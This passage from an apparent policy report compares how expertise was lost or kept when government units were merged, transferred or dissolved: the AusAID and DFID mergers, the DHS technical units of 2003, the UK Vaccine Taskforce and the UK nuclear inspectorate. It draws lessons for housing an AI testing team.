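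Joint working groups designed the new arrangements, mostly by consensus, but AusAID's staff had little power when they disagreed with the foreign affairs department. They got their way only once, on keeping development policy and operational systems together, and the department later reversed that decision.

Career incentives then made the problem worse, because officials had concluded that development work would not get them promoted. A mid-level posting in Europe could attract 50 applicants, while equivalent posts in some important neighbouring countries attracted two or three, and some of the harder jobs attracted none.

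### How much experience Australia lost

Moore estimates that DFAT lost up to 2,000 years of development experience. About half of that comes from AusAID's former head of human resources, who said that almost 1,000 years were lost around the time of the merger. The rest comes from unnamed insiders, who calculated that another 1,000 had been lost since. Moore gives no calculation alongside either figure. His later summary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says more cautiously that up to 2,000 years "may have been lost".

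The figure for lost experience needs a baseline. Moore puts DFAT's net gain in staff from the merger at around 2,000 people. If they averaged only five years' experience each, they would have had 10,000 years in total. Losing the first 1,000 would mean losing a tenth, which is what an organisation with 10 per cent attrition might lose in any ordinary year. Losing the second 1,000 over about five years would be less than normal attrition. But 1,000 years could also be 50 people with 20 years each, and losing them could cripple a specialist agency. The total does not show which of these happened, and it leaves out the experience that newcomers brought and that remaining staff gained. It is best read as a sign of how alarmed insiders were.

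Other evidence supports their concern. In a 2015 survey of people who worked with the aid programme, two-thirds pointed to falling expertise, although Moore understood that the 2018 survey would show some recovery. In 2018 a board that approved large aid projects reportedly sent back more than half of the new designs for more work. Some designs took three or four times as long as the department's target of six to nine months.

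Official results remained good, and Moore has a convincing explanation. Large aid projects run for five to seven years, so the latest results, for 2016-17, came largely from projects that AusAID had designed. Budget cuts also extended old projects and delayed the need for new ones. A loss of design skill in 2013 might therefore not show in the results until about 2018. But the rejected designs are weaker evidence of decline than Moore suggests. DFAT had created the board only in 2017, with an independent chair, and his interviewees said it brought greater rigour, so part of the high rejection rate may reflect stricter review.

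The merger also helped give Pacific islanders much wider access to seasonal work in Australia, which AusAID had tried and failed to do for years. DFAT had more influence in government, and by late 2018 the scheme covered all the Pacific island countries and had no cap on numbers. Moore also credits the merger with stronger policy on humanitarian aid and gender equality.

### Where the two mergers agree

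In both countries the foreign ministry kept the aid programme running but lost some of its capacity to design and manage aid. Each ministry began with a highly integrated model, removed senior development posts, and later tried to rebuild expertise. Dayant and Pryke, in *Written evidence submitted by Alexandre Dayant & Jonathan Pryke (INR0077)*, told British MPs that expertise had been the greatest loss in Australia, and that DFAT was rebuilding it from a much smaller base.

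Both ministries also gave ambitious development staff a chance to leave development work for diplomatic posts. By January 2024, 13 of Britain's 155 heads of overseas missions had come from DFID, and about 20 senior AusAID staff had become heads or deputy heads of Australian missions. These moves put development experience where decisions were made, but a health specialist who becomes an ambassador no longer works on health, and Moore found little movement in the other direction. Neither ministry would necessarily record such a move as attrition, because the person is still on the payroll.

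The biggest confounder in both cases is that the merger coincided with aid cuts, so neither can show what a merger does without them. In Australia, large cuts began at the same time as the merger (Devpolicy Blog, 2020). New Zealand's case helps a little. It merged its aid agency into the foreign ministry in 2009 and also saw a big fall in expertise, but the blog's main alternative explanation there is an interfering foreign minister rather than aid cuts. Canada merged its aid agency in 2013 and gave a chief development officer the power to approve major spending, but an international review in 2018 found that keeping enough development expertise was still a challenge. Similar trouble in four countries makes it more likely that absorption itself does some of the damage, though none of them shows how much.

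Britain lost the adviser roles even though officials knew that the merger put development expertise at risk. Two weeks after Johnson announced the merger, Moore (2020), in *Can the UK avoid Australia's integration errors?*, called it a strategic error but said Britain could reduce the harm by studying Australia's merger. British officials consulted their counterparts abroad, who warned them that they might lose development expertise, and the FCDO recorded the risk.

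### British development staff since 2024

When the NAO reported in March 2024, the FCDO was trying to rebuild. It had set up a Development Faculty to provide training, and a two-year programme to put its new skills framework into practice. By July 2025, before that programme could have finished, the department was planning staff cuts. Olly Robbins, then its permanent secretary, said that month that it might cut up to 25 per cent of its staff, according to Civil Service World's *Olly Robbins*. He said he wanted to avoid losing valuable experience, and had a £290 million fund for reshaping the workforce. Bond, the network of British aid organisations, feared that development staff would suffer most.

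In December 2025 Nick Dyer, second permanent secretary at the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), told MPs that the department could not keep up every area it had worked on for the past 25 to 30 years, the aid news site Devex reported. By then the department had given official notice of up to 1,885 potential redundancies. Most of the cuts were to fall on the roughly 6,000 staff in Britain rather than the 2,000 overseas, according to Civil Service World's *FCDO's domestic staff to 'bear brunt' of job cuts, perm sec says*. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness for the staff told MPs that nobody had first worked out what each part of the department did.

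The International Development Committee, the MPs who oversee aid, asked for a pause in the FCDO's cuts. Markson (2025), in *Halt FCDO cuts before 'prized expertise is lost for good'*, reported a letter from the committee's chair, Sarah Champion, warning of an exodus of expertise. The committee repeated the request in February 2026 in *Future of UK aid and development assistance* (2026). According to Devex, it wanted a structured assessment of the staff the department needed before the cuts went any further. In its April response, the government refused to pause but partly accepted some staffing recommendations, according to a summary of the committee's publication.

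That same month Robbins lost his job over an unrelated matter. Taylor (2026) reported in *The Foreign Office Is Leaderless Amid A Restructuring* that he left behind a proposal to cut the wage bill by 25 to 30 per cent. In June, union members at the department voted to strike over the plans, according to Civil Service World's *FCDO officials vote for strike action over restructure plans* (2026). By November the department had a new permanent secretary, Lindy Cameron, and a new foreign secretary, Ed Miliband (Foreign Affairs Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026).

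DFID would have shrunk even without the merger, because the government was reducing aid to 0.3 per cent of national income. But the merger changed who decides what to keep. A separate DFID could have chosen which of its own specialists to protect, whereas the FCDO's leaders have to weigh a development economist against a diplomat. In the International Development Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the new development minister, Kirsty McNeill, said that the merger lets a development minister draw on "a much wider toolkit".

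Between June and August 2026, 375 civil servants left under the restructuring, according to a ministerial answer in UK Parliament's *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office* (2026). They made up about 5 per cent of the roughly 8,000 people the department employed in late 2025. The answer does not count development specialists separately, and the NAO's count of adviser roles stops at 2022, so neither source shows how many of the remaining 747 roles have gone.

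## Technical units transferred into the US Department of Homeland Security, 2003

When the United States set up the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in 2003, it moved several small technical units whole, at least on paper. This is closer to the transfer of an AI testing team than the aid mergers, which scattered specialists through a larger ministry. Two of the units fared badly. Almost none of the staff of the National Infrastructure Protection Center, the FBI's cyber-threat unit, moved with their posts. The Environmental Measurements Laboratory, a federal radiation laboratory in New York, arrived with its staff but then lost much of its work.

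### How the department came together

Congress passed the Homeland Security Act in November 2002, and the transfers began on 1 March 2003. By the usual count, 22 existing bodies contributed offices or functions. GAO's *Transfer of Budgetary Resources to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS)* (2004) counts 29 functions from 10 parent agencies, with funding for the equivalent of 181,875 full-time staff. About 97 per cent of that total came from seven large organisations that moved whole, such as the Coast Guard and the Secret Service. The small technical units were among the other 3 per cent, which officials had to separate from agencies that continued to operate.

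More than a year later, the old agencies were still providing DHS with services such as payroll and computer networks under at least 50 agreements. GAO found that those agencies had generally cut their staffing budgets by as much as DHS had gained. But a budgeted post can be vacant, so the matching budget changes did not show that any staff had moved.

### 307 posts and 18 people

The FBI's National Infrastructure Protection Center was one of five units that formed DHS's Information Analysis and Infrastructure Protection directorate. The other four came from the departments of Commerce, Defense and Energy and from the General Services Administration. Under the Homeland Security Act, the FBI kept the centre's Computer Investigations and Operations Section.

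The table uses figures from the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Survey of the Information Analysis and Infrastructure Protection Directorate* (2004). The remaining posts stayed vacant for the directorate's first six months.

| Unit | Posts inherited | Filled by people who moved | Share filled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Infrastructure Protection Center | 307 | 18 | 6 |
| The other four units together | 192 | 156 | 81 |
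| All five | 499 | 174 | 35 |

Some of the 289 vacant posts may already have been empty at the FBI, so fewer than 289 people may have stayed behind. InternetNews' *Help Wanted* reported that the FBI had kept at least a third of the centre's computer crime analysts, and that other staff had moved to different FBI jobs. The FBI was also expanding. For fiscal 2004 the Justice Department requested 1,868 more FBI staff for cybercrime, counterterrorism and other work, though it told GAO that the request was unrelated to the transfer.

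The other four units joined the same directorate at the same time and faced the same crowded offices, yet staff who transferred filled four-fifths of their posts. Conditions at DHS therefore can't explain most of the gap. The comparison is rough because about half of the 192 posts came from the National Communications System, the only one of the five units to keep its old name and mission, and its staff may have had less reason to leave. Even so, the most likely explanation is that the centre's staff could keep working for the FBI in jobs that used the same skills.

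### Rebuilding the cyber function

The directorate was authorised to have 692 staff in fiscal 2004, four times the number who had moved into it. Its executives told the DHS Office of Inspector General that they struggled to hire people who had, or could quickly get, the necessary security clearances. They also could not connect to secure systems and databases at other agencies. Some staff worked at scattered sites around Washington, and others shared a single workstation at headquarters. In April 2004 Hal Rogers, a Republican congressman, called the directorate "severely understaffed" and its clearance process "turtle-slow", according to Government Executive.

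DHS set up a National Cyber Security Division in 2003, but its director, Amit Yoran, did not arrive until mid-October, seven months after the transfer. Nextgov's *Inspector general* (2004) reported that he began weekly staff meetings on priorities in February 2004. Officials drafted three structures for the division over four months and defended the revisions as necessary. Senior staff then began to leave. In January 2005, the assistant secretary for infrastructure protection and the directorate's deputy director for cybersecurity both planned to leave, according to Route Fifty's *Exodus from DHS' upper tier accelerates* (2005).

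DHS still lacked a fully working cyber function about two years after the transfer. eWeek's *DHS Progress Proves Elusive* reported that GAO had found the directorate had yet to address any of its cybersecurity responsibilities, despite a total budget of more than $1.7 billion for 2004 and 2005. The inspector general's 2004 assessment was less harsh, and Nextgov summarised it as partial success. Both watchdogs were assessing a new organisation with a wider job than the FBI centre had done, so the missing staff explain only part of the delay.

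More recently, DHS has moved cyber staff without moving the cyber function itself. Its current cyber agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, sent about 70 people to other DHS offices in a year and received more than 30, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA’s acting chief says 70 staff were reassigned to other DHS offices* (2026). Some members of Congress worried that the agency was losing experienced cyber staff.

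### The laboratory's staff and budget

The Environmental Measurements Laboratory, which originated in the Manhattan Project, specialised in measuring very low levels of radiation, such as fallout from distant nuclear tests. The main source on its transfer from the Department of Energy is a May 2007 hearing, published as the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Transitioning the Environmental Measurements Laboratory to the Department of Homeland Security* (2008).

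The committee had helped write the Act that moved the laboratory, which gave it a reason to blame DHS's managers rather than the move itself. Committee staff called the case one of "government mismanagement and incompetence" in a briefing written before anyone had testified. The most useful evidence comes from people who had worked with the laboratory, including Anthony Fainberg, a physicist who managed radiation research at DHS and resigned over his superiors' treatment of the laboratory.

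The laboratory had 54 employees when it moved in 2003 and 35 by the time of the hearing. The number with doctorates fell from 12 to 7, and the number whose highest degree was a master's fell from 18 to 11. Fainberg gave slightly different totals of 60 and 34.

A ban on hiring could account for most of the loss of staff, even if hardly anyone left because of the transfer. According to Fainberg, DHS did not let the laboratory replace people who left. At a normal attrition rate of 10 per cent a year, similar to that of the agricultural research agencies before their move, a team of 54 that could hire nobody would have shrunk to 35 over the same four years and two months. On Fainberg's totals, about five more people left than that rate would predict. Many of the staff were already close to retirement, though he believed that some who retired from 2005 onwards did so out of disappointment or outrage.

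The laboratory had also been shrinking for years. The Energy Department had once employed about 120 people there, but Fainberg thought the department had let it become a neglected backwater. The building was run-down, and he considered the rent far too high.

There is less evidence about money. Charles McBrearty, who had directed the laboratories that analyse nuclear-test samples for the US Air Force, recalled a DHS official putting the running cost at about $10 million a year in 2005. A figure for a single year cannot show whether the budget rose or fell after the transfer.

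### What DHS closed

DHS gave the laboratory the mission of applying science to preventing, protecting against and responding to radiological and nuclear events, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Survey of the Science and Technology Directorate* (2004). The directorate, which ran the laboratory, nevertheless closed the two best-known programmes there within three years.

One programme checked how accurately laboratories measured radioactive material. From 1976, scientists in New York sent them samples containing known amounts and compared their reported results with the true values. About 150 laboratories were taking part by the time DHS ended the programme in 2004. Caroline Purdy, the official who ordered the closure, later told committee staff that she remembered no meetings about the programme and had assumed the Energy Department's laboratories would do the work.

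Washington State's health department had used the free tests to support its decisions in radiation emergencies. It switched to a commercial service, but by 2007 it could not afford to take part fully. Meanwhile, the New York laboratory gave away or disposed of equipment worth more than $1.7 million, including new flasks and beakers that went to a local high school.

The other programme, which dated from 1963, was a network of more than 70 radiation monitoring sites around the world. DHS shut it down in October 2005 and cancelled a detector planned for north-east China, near the North Korean border. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon a year later. The subcommittee's chairman, Brad Miller, emphasised this but admitted that nobody could know how much the detector would have helped.

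DHS also ended the laboratory's work for the Air Force, which had brought in only $200,000 to $300,000 a year, and cut its training for New York's emergency services by two-thirds. Fainberg concluded that managers were closing projects one by one until they could say that the laboratory had no function. He could not prove it, and a senior official told him he was wrong. But in September 2005, five months after Fainberg resigned, John Clarke, the DHS official who oversaw the laboratory, told the Air Force that the department had decided to close it. While officials were drafting the closure plan, the directorate told Congress that the laboratory would "serve an enduring role". The head of the directorate never signed the plan.

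### Why the new parent had no use for it

DHS argued that the laboratory cost too much and did not fit what Clarke called the department's "Business Model". Managers also said that it had no unique skills and could not compete with the Energy Department's much larger national laboratories.

The case for closure had some merit. Marc Mandler, a Coast Guard research director who reviewed the laboratory with Clarke in 2004, thought many of its staff resisted change but found others technically proficient and willing to adapt. Fainberg himself agreed that some of its work didn't suit the new department. McBrearty, who had travelled to Washington to argue against closure, testified that the Air Force had moved most of its work to two of the national laboratories and, after some short-term disruption, was "generally comfortable" with the result. The government therefore kept much of that capacity,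 although the New York laboratory lost it. McBrearty still thought DHS had undervalued the experience and international contacts of the laboratory's staff.

DHS took on the laboratory without deciding what it was for. Fainberg saw little sign that anyone had thought seriously about the question, and later heard managers complain that the laboratory did not know its mission. The directorate was still forming, and a senior executive described it to the inspector general as a "startup within a merger". It was short of staff, office space and reliable IT. Its fiscal 2004 budget did include $127 million for radiological and nuclear countermeasures, more than twelve times what the laboratory reportedly cost to run. But nearly all of Fainberg's research budget went to the large national laboratories. DHS could buy the expertise from them, so it had little need for a small laboratory of its own.

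A further reorganisation in 2005 weakened the laboratory's position. DHS transferred most of its radiological work from the directorate to a new Domestic Nuclear Detection Office, but the laboratory remained in the directorate, under managers who were no longer responsible for its main subject.

Those managers still controlled the laboratory's spending closely. Clarke, who said he was worried about its financial management, questioned travel plans and small purchases. Mandler respected Clarke but called this oversight "micromanagement without direction". The laboratory also had no access to DHS's internal network until 2005, when it got four connected computers for more than 40 people.

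Fainberg resigned after Clarke held up the purchase of a neutron detector for an experiment that senior managers had already approved. The experiment was to measure the neutrons that cosmic rays produce when they strike a ship, because these could hide the signal from smuggled nuclear material. The experiment went ahead after he resigned, and he thought this was probably because of the fuss.

The laboratory was already in decline before it moved to DHS in 2003, but its two best-known programmes were still running, and DHS chose to end them. The Energy Department had paid the laboratory little attention, so it might also have ended them.

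### What survived

Jay Cohen, a retired admiral who took over the directorate in August 2006, dropped the closure plan. He told committee staff that he wanted to make the laboratory one of DHS's main centres for testing and evaluating equipment. The Domestic Nuclear Detection Office planned to use about ten of the laboratory's staff. By 2007, however, DHS was finishing the removal of the chemistry facilities used for the laboratory's old quality checks. DHS later renamed the laboratory the National Urban Security Technology Laboratory, and it tested equipment for emergency services.

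Other DHS research staff were leaving too. In March 2007, according to Government Executive's *Lawmaker unhappy with Homeland Security research agency* (2007), the chairman of another House subcommittee complained of management problems and the loss of "the best and the brightest minds" from the directorate, but gave no figures. Fainberg said that the Transportation Security Laboratory, which tests explosives detectors for airports, had gone from about 80 staff to 54 in a few years. It lost about the same proportion of its staff as in New York, but he had also heard that the laboratory's budget had halved in the latest year, which could explain much of the loss.

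In June 2003, DHS took over the site and running costs of the Plum Island Animal Disease Center, a laboratory off Long Island that studies livestock diseases such as foot-and-mouth. But the Homeland Security Act guaranteed the Department of Agriculture continued access for research and diagnosis, as GAO later told Congress. Only 17 Agriculture Department staff transferred to DHS, and not until March 2004.

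The department that most needed the research therefore continued it, whatever DHS decided about the site. In *Plum Island Animal Disease Center*, GAO judged that the two departments were coordinating their current work successfully, though this does not show how many scientists stayed or how much they produced. The arrangement also did not secure the laboratory's future on the island. GAO found that the departments were still assessing their long-term plans, and by the 2007 hearing Fainberg had read press reports that DHS meant to close the site and move its work elsewhere, probably with mostly new staff.

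## The UK Vaccine Taskforce and its dissolution

The UK Vaccine Taskforce was among the most admired units in its government, unlike the radiation laboratory in New York. Ministers set it up in April 2020 to find and buy Covid-19 vaccines, moved part of it to a second department in 2021, and closed it in 2022. In 2023 the government presented its first AI taskforce as modelled on this one. The case shows that a unit that relies on outside experts can be split up and closed once the emergency is over.

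### Outside experts in the business department

Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, wanted a dedicated vaccine team separate from the health department, so the taskforce began in the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy. Kate Bingham, the taskforce's first chair, recalled in a witness statement published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that the original civil servants knew little about the pharmaceutical industry and had no close relationships with vaccine companies. Vallance added a board of outside advisers.

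Boris Johnson appointed Bingham, a biotechnology investor, in May 2020, and she left that December. She worked within the business department but reported directly to the prime minister, according to the taskforce's report on 2020. Ian McCubbin, a pharmaceutical executive who led the taskforce's manufacturing work, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that she seldom used this direct line but that having it was very important. Her deputy was Clive Dix, a scientist from the drug industry. Other outsiders covered clinical trials and British biotechnology firms, while civil servants ran the negotiations and dealt with the rest of government.

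Four ministers, from the health and business departments, the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, had to approve all of the taskforce's vaccine deals and any manufacturing spending above £70 million, according to the UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce* (2023). McCubbin compared this panel to a drug company's investment committee. In July 2020 the Treasury agreed a £5.2 billion programme, funded from the government's reserve. The experts could therefore take proposals directly to ministers who had the authority and money to approve them.

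### What the taskforce bought

The taskforce estimated that any one vaccine had a 5 to 10 per cent chance of working, so it ordered seven, based on four technologies. If each had succeeded or failed independently, the chance of at least one working would have been 30 to 52 per cent. The British regulator had approved all seven by the end of 2022. The estimate was far too pessimistic, so some of the credit belongs to the companies and universities that developed the vaccines.

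The clearest sign of the taskforce's own contribution is its speed. Britain signed with Pfizer on 20 July 2020, two days before the United States and almost four months before the European Union. It gave the first Pfizer dose outside a clinical trial on 8 December. The head of the National Audit Office said in its *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020) that the government had worked "quickly and effectively" to secure vaccines.

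By September 2022 people in the UK had received more than 150 million doses. The National Audit Office's *The rollout of the COVID-19 vaccination programme in England* (2022) put deaths averted by September 2021 at up to 128,000, though much of that was due to the health service, which gave the injections. The auditors judged the whole £8.3 billion programme good value for money (Markson, 2022, *NAO lauds vaccine rollout but flags staff-fatigue concerns*).

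The table shows how the orders changed, from the government's review.

| Vaccine | First order (million doses) | Order at 30 September 2022 (million doses) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-AstraZeneca | 100 | 100 | About half used in the UK, half offered for donation |
| Pfizer-BioNTech | 40 | 189 | In use |
| Moderna | 17 | 77 | In use |
| Novavax | 60 | 1–16 | Order cut |
| Sanofi-GSK | 60 | 7.5 | Order cut |
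| Valneva | 60 | 0 | Contract cancelled |
| Janssen | 30 | 0 | Order cut to 20 million, all donated |

### Two changes of parent

In March 2021 the UK government (2021) announced that the taskforce would become a joint unit of the business and health departments, with no change to staff arrangements. From August the health department was responsible for vaccine supply and overseas donations, while the business department continued to work on building up British manufacturing. In September 2021 the taskforce had 270 staff, including civil servants, people on loan from industry and contractors, according to the UK government's *VTF objectives and membership of the steering group* (2021).

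The second change split the taskforce. On 1 October 2022 vaccine supply became a permanent function of the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), the health department's agency for protecting the public from infectious disease. The manufacturing work went to the Office for Life Sciences, a small unit shared by two departments. Taskforce staff were to join a new directorate at UKHSA, and ministers said the move would preserve the taskforce's skills and operating model (Markson, 2022, *Vaccine Taskforce to become part of UK Health Security Agency*). Maggie Throup, then a health minister, wanted the agency to inherit the taskforce's "excellent relationships with industry" and "culture of delivering at pace" (Pink Sheet, 2022).

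UKHSA was a difficult place to preserve them because it was a year old and shrinking fast. Jenny Harries, its chief executive, told a joint hearing of two Commons committees in November 2022 that its workforce had fallen from a peak of about 18,000, counting the bodies that formed it, to about 6,700. Only 30 per cent of its posts had been permanent when it opened, and its budget ran for a single year.

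Most of the people who had made the taskforce successful had gone by then. McCubbin named eight, including Bingham and himself, but only the negotiator Madelaine McTernan, who was now director general, was on the steering group in October 2021. Some of the others may have stayed in less prominent roles. Bingham and McCubbin had both left before the first change of parent department took effect, because their temporary work was over and not because of the reorganisation. The government's review does not record how many of the 270 staff moved to the successor bodies, so it is impossible to estimate how many more people than usual left in 2022.

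### What lapsed before the taskforce closed

Two months after the closure, Bingham told the joint hearing that Britain no longer had an expert leader to coordinate its work on vaccines, and that officials were dismantling what the taskforce had built. She had first blamed inexperience but was beginning to think the dismantling was deliberate policy. In January 2024 Dix told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the activities behind the taskforce's success were "literally gone". Both had a stake in the argument, since the government had not adopted their plan for a successor. Most of their main examples date from before October 2022, when the taskforce still existed.

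Dix considered Valneva the worst case. The company was making a traditional vaccine from inactivated virus in Livingston, Scotland. The government cancelled its contract in September 2021, a month before the company reported good results from its final trial, according to Research Professional News' *Kate Bingham warns cancellation of vaccine contract could affect UK’s capability*. The regulator approved the vaccine in April 2022. Dix said the cancellation also lost Valneva a European contract and almost ruined the company. The government's review describes the cuts to orders as case-by-case decisions about what the country still needed.

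By that standard the decision is defensible, because Britain already had enough vaccine. But the contract also paid for a factory that could be useful in another pandemic. The health department had taken over vaccine supply a month before the cancellation, while the business department kept responsibility for manufacturing. Splitting supply from manufacturing may have made the contract easier to cancel, although no witness said so and ministers might have cancelled it anyway.

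The UK also lost the Vaccines Manufacturing and Innovation Centre in Oxfordshire. The government put £141 million into it during the pandemic to enlarge it and open it sooner. Other factories met the demand first, and in April 2022 the centre's board sold it to Catalent, a US-based manufacturer, which later suspended spending on the site. McCubbin thought the centre had become too expensive to run, but called losing it a mistake for pandemic preparedness. Dix thought turning it into a large factory had been the wrong decision, according to The Independent's *UK needs ‘flexible’ vaccine capacity ‘to lead globally in pandemic preparedness’*.

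Dix also complained that the government had come to rely on mRNA vaccines, which carry genetic instructions for making part of a virus. The order figures support this. Combined orders for Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines, both of which use mRNA, rose from 57 million doses to 266 million. By September 2022 AstraZeneca had delivered its whole order, and the other four companies had at most 23.5 million doses on order between them. This reliance had a medical basis, as the government's vaccine advisers had recommended mRNA boosters, partly because of a trial that the taskforce had funded. Their advice was sound for Covid-19, but it doesn't address Dix's point that a different virus might need a different technology.

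McCubbin agreed that Britain's reputation with vaccine companies had suffered, but he did not necessarily blame the closure. He thought companies had concluded from the government's treatment of Valneva and Novavax that it did not want a long-term relationship. The end of the emergency is a strong rival explanation for all these losses. Once most people had been vaccinated, ministers had less reason to pay for spare factories and surplus doses, whichever department was in charge.

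### What the successors kept

The government replied to Bingham and Dix that the taskforce was never meant to last and that its work had continued. The science department called the taskforce "a temporary unit" in a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. Harries told the joint hearing that UKHSA had absorbed the taskforce and was still working with industry, and that Bingham might not be seeing everything that was happening. She said the first priority had been to move the staff across without disrupting vaccinations.

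Vaccinations continued, and by the end of November 2022 the health service had given about 16 million autumn boosters. But officials had planned that campaign and bought its vaccines over the spring and summer, before the transfer. Australia's aid results likewise held up for some years after the merger because they came from projects designed before it.

The partnership with Moderna is a better test because it was unfinished when the taskforce closed. The two sides had agreed the main terms in June 2022, but Bingham complained in November that they still had no binding contract. Neil O'Brien, a health minister, replied that Britain was buying a permanent ability to make vaccines, which took longer to negotiate than an order for doses. The two sides signed before the end of the year. By February 2024 UKHSA was running the partnership and Moderna's laboratories were under construction in Oxfordshire.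 Harries hoped that within two years they would give Britain the option of 250 million doses in a pandemic. The successor bodies therefore kept enough commercial knowledge to complete and manage a complex deal.

They also kept the taskforce's investment in laboratory testing at Porton Down, the government's research site in Wiltshire. UKHSA (2023) launched a Vaccine Development and Evaluation Centre there, which Harries described as a "front door" for companies with new vaccines. Dix thought its staff were very good analysts but said none of them understood what the industry was doing or could set a strategy.

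The taskforce's written advice did not reach the people who needed it. In December 2020 Bingham, Dix and their colleagues recommended a permanent National Vaccines Agency within the business department. Dix said the taskforce's director general told him not to publish the recommendations. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published them on 28 February 2024. The BMJ reported that Harries, whose agency had been responsible for vaccine supply for nearly 17 months, told the committee that day that she had not seen them before. She added that parts could be taken forward, but that the result "won't be a vaccine task force". Ministers had promised more in 2022, when they said they would preserve the taskforce's operating model.

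Harries also pointed out that the taskforce soon had a budget of about £9 billion, while UKHSA's was £395 million. This comparison exaggerates the cost of keeping the taskforce's expertise. The taskforce had spent £3.3 billion on developing and buying vaccines by the end of October 2021, according to UK Parliament's *Vaccine Taskforce* (2022). A small expert team with no vaccines to buy would need only a fraction of that.

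The NAO's two reports confirm that the taskforce performed well, but they can't settle the dispute over whether its functions survived because they came out before it closed. Parliamentary committees have mostly sided with the critics. After the November 2022 hearing, the Commons science committee asked O'Brien who was now leading the government's work with regulators, industry and universities (Research Professional News, *Government questioned on its coordination of work with regulators, industry and universities*). In December 2024, the House of Lords science committee called for a "peacetime vaccines taskforce" and a Chief Vaccines Officer (Cozier, 2024, *Concerns raised about UK vaccine manufacture capability*).

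The committees relied on testimony, some of it from people who had left government, but Harries's own evidence supports the complaint about leadership. She told MPs that the health department had overall responsibility for pandemic preparedness and that her agency only contributed to it. With supply in one body and manufacturing in another, nobody had the job that Bingham had done. Harries herself thought that Britain was "marginally better" prepared than before the pandemic and had not necessarily lost the people and skills.

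### Short appointments and personal authority

Short appointments let the taskforce recruit people who would probably never have joined the civil service. They could judge a vaccine's prospects, and company executives already knew and trusted them. Such people will interrupt their careers for several months in a national emergency, particularly if they have a clear goal and a prime minister who wants weekly briefings, but few would do so for routine work.

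Outsiders can also teach permanent staff. McCubbin worked alongside Ruth Todd, an official from the car industry, who was running manufacturing and supply without his help by the end of 2020. But this only works if the person who learned the job stays, and Todd was not on the steering group ten months later. Judging which untested technology to back is also harder to teach, and a chief executive's trust is harder to pass on. Dix told MPs that a small group had learned the taskforce's lessons, but that these had never entered the government's thinking.

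Bingham's authority was personal too. It came from a letter of appointment and the support of one prime minister, so her successors could not count on the same influence. The taskforce's work lasted best where it did not depend on any individual, as with signed contracts, laboratories and a permanent body responsible for vaccine supply.

An AI testing team needs to be more permanent than the taskforce was. Once Britain had enough vaccine, the taskforce's most urgent job was done, but companies keep releasing new AI models to test. A team that hires its experts for a year or two has to keep finding equally good replacements, who need time to overlap with the people leaving. It also needs access to models and ministers that doesn't depend on who chairs it. Bingham reached a similar view about vaccines. In July 2022 she said the government should recruit more scientific and commercial experts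 of its own and "shouldn’t be scrambling" for outsiders, and that she would not take the job again, according to Markson (2022), in *Government 'shouldn’t be scrambling' for external hires, Kate Bingham says*.

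## The UK nuclear inspectorate's move out of the Health and Safety Executive

The British government moved its nuclear inspectors out of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the public body that enforces workplace safety law, partly to attract and keep specialists. The inspectors had belonged to HSE's Nuclear Installations Inspectorate. In 2011 ministers turned HSE's nuclear staff into an agency within HSE, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). In 2014 they made ONR a public corporation, which employs its own staff outside the civil service. Recruitment had already improved after pay rises inside HSE, so the new legal form can explain only part of the improvement.

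### The shortage of inspectors

Operators need the inspectors' permission for steps such as restarting a reactor after a statutory shutdown, so a shortage of inspectors can keep a plant idle. The Department of Energy and Climate Change made the case for a new regulator in *Creation of the Statutory Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR)* (2011). It said declining interest in nuclear power since the 1980s had contributed to the shortage by leaving an ageing workforce and fewer graduates with nuclear training. A new inspector took four years to train. In January 2008 the government backed new nuclear power stations, which meant more work for the inspectors and more competition for people with their skills.

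Prospect, the inspectors' union, had already complained that their pay was below market rates. Its *Pay crisis threatens nuclear fallout* said that there were about 150 inspectors, 35 too few for existing work, and that HSE was keeping some on past the age of 60. Macalister (2009), in *Nuclear industry*, reported similar figures from an official briefing drafted in January 2009. The inspectorate had 166 inspectors but needed 192 for existing sites, and 228 by 2011 if it was also to assess new reactor designs. A quarter of them would be over 60 within two to three years.

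The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, which owns Britain's older nuclear sites, gave the government an example of what the inspectorate's staff shortage cost. One of the authority's reactors had been idle for over a year while the operator revised the safety case. The authority attributed about two months of this to the shortage and valued the lost electricity at around £10 million a month. The authority, which had an interest in faster approvals, told the government that such losses greatly outweighed the extra cost of a better-staffed regulator.

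### What Stone recommended

In 2008 the government asked Tim Stone, its adviser on nuclear policy, to review the regulator. He reported in December that it was "significantly under-resourced for its predicted future workload". He called for 25 per cent more pay for new recruits and a rise for existing staff, according to Personnel Today's *25% pay increase needed to meet nuclear safety watchdog recruitment target*. Meanwhile, the inspectorate was hiring temporary staff and relying on French and American regulators for some of the work.

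Stone also recommended that the regulator should have its own governing body and enough control over its money and staffing to meet its needs, and that the government should consider moving the transport department's team for radioactive materials into it. The government accepted his 14 recommendations.

Inspectors' pay changed much faster than the inspectorate's legal form. Inspectors received a 15 per cent rise in October 2007, before Stone's review began, and the government approved another large increase in 2008/9. In October 2009 a visiting team of foreign regulators, organised by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), expected the inspectorate to become a separate corporation in 2010. It became one in 2014, more than five years after Stone reported.

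### From directorate to agency to corporation

The government had begun to bring nuclear regulation together in 2007, when it transferred its offices for nuclear security and safeguards (checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons) from the trade department to HSE. In 2009 it considered making the enlarged directorate an agency of HSE, but decided that an agency without its own legal identity would not have enough control over money and staff. It drafted an order to create a corporation instead, but ran out of parliamentary time before the 2010 election. The next government set up the agency after all, as a stopgap until it could pass a law.

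The new agency opened on 1 April 2011 and had 421 staff by August. Another 16 were due to join from the transport department that October. The table shows how the regulator's position changed at each step.

| Feature | HSE directorate, to 2011 | HSE agency, 2011–14 | Public corporation, from 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Civil service terms, with special rises for inspectors | No change | Sets its own terms, within government guidelines |
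| Hiring | Needs approval from elsewhere in government | No change | Makes its own decisions |
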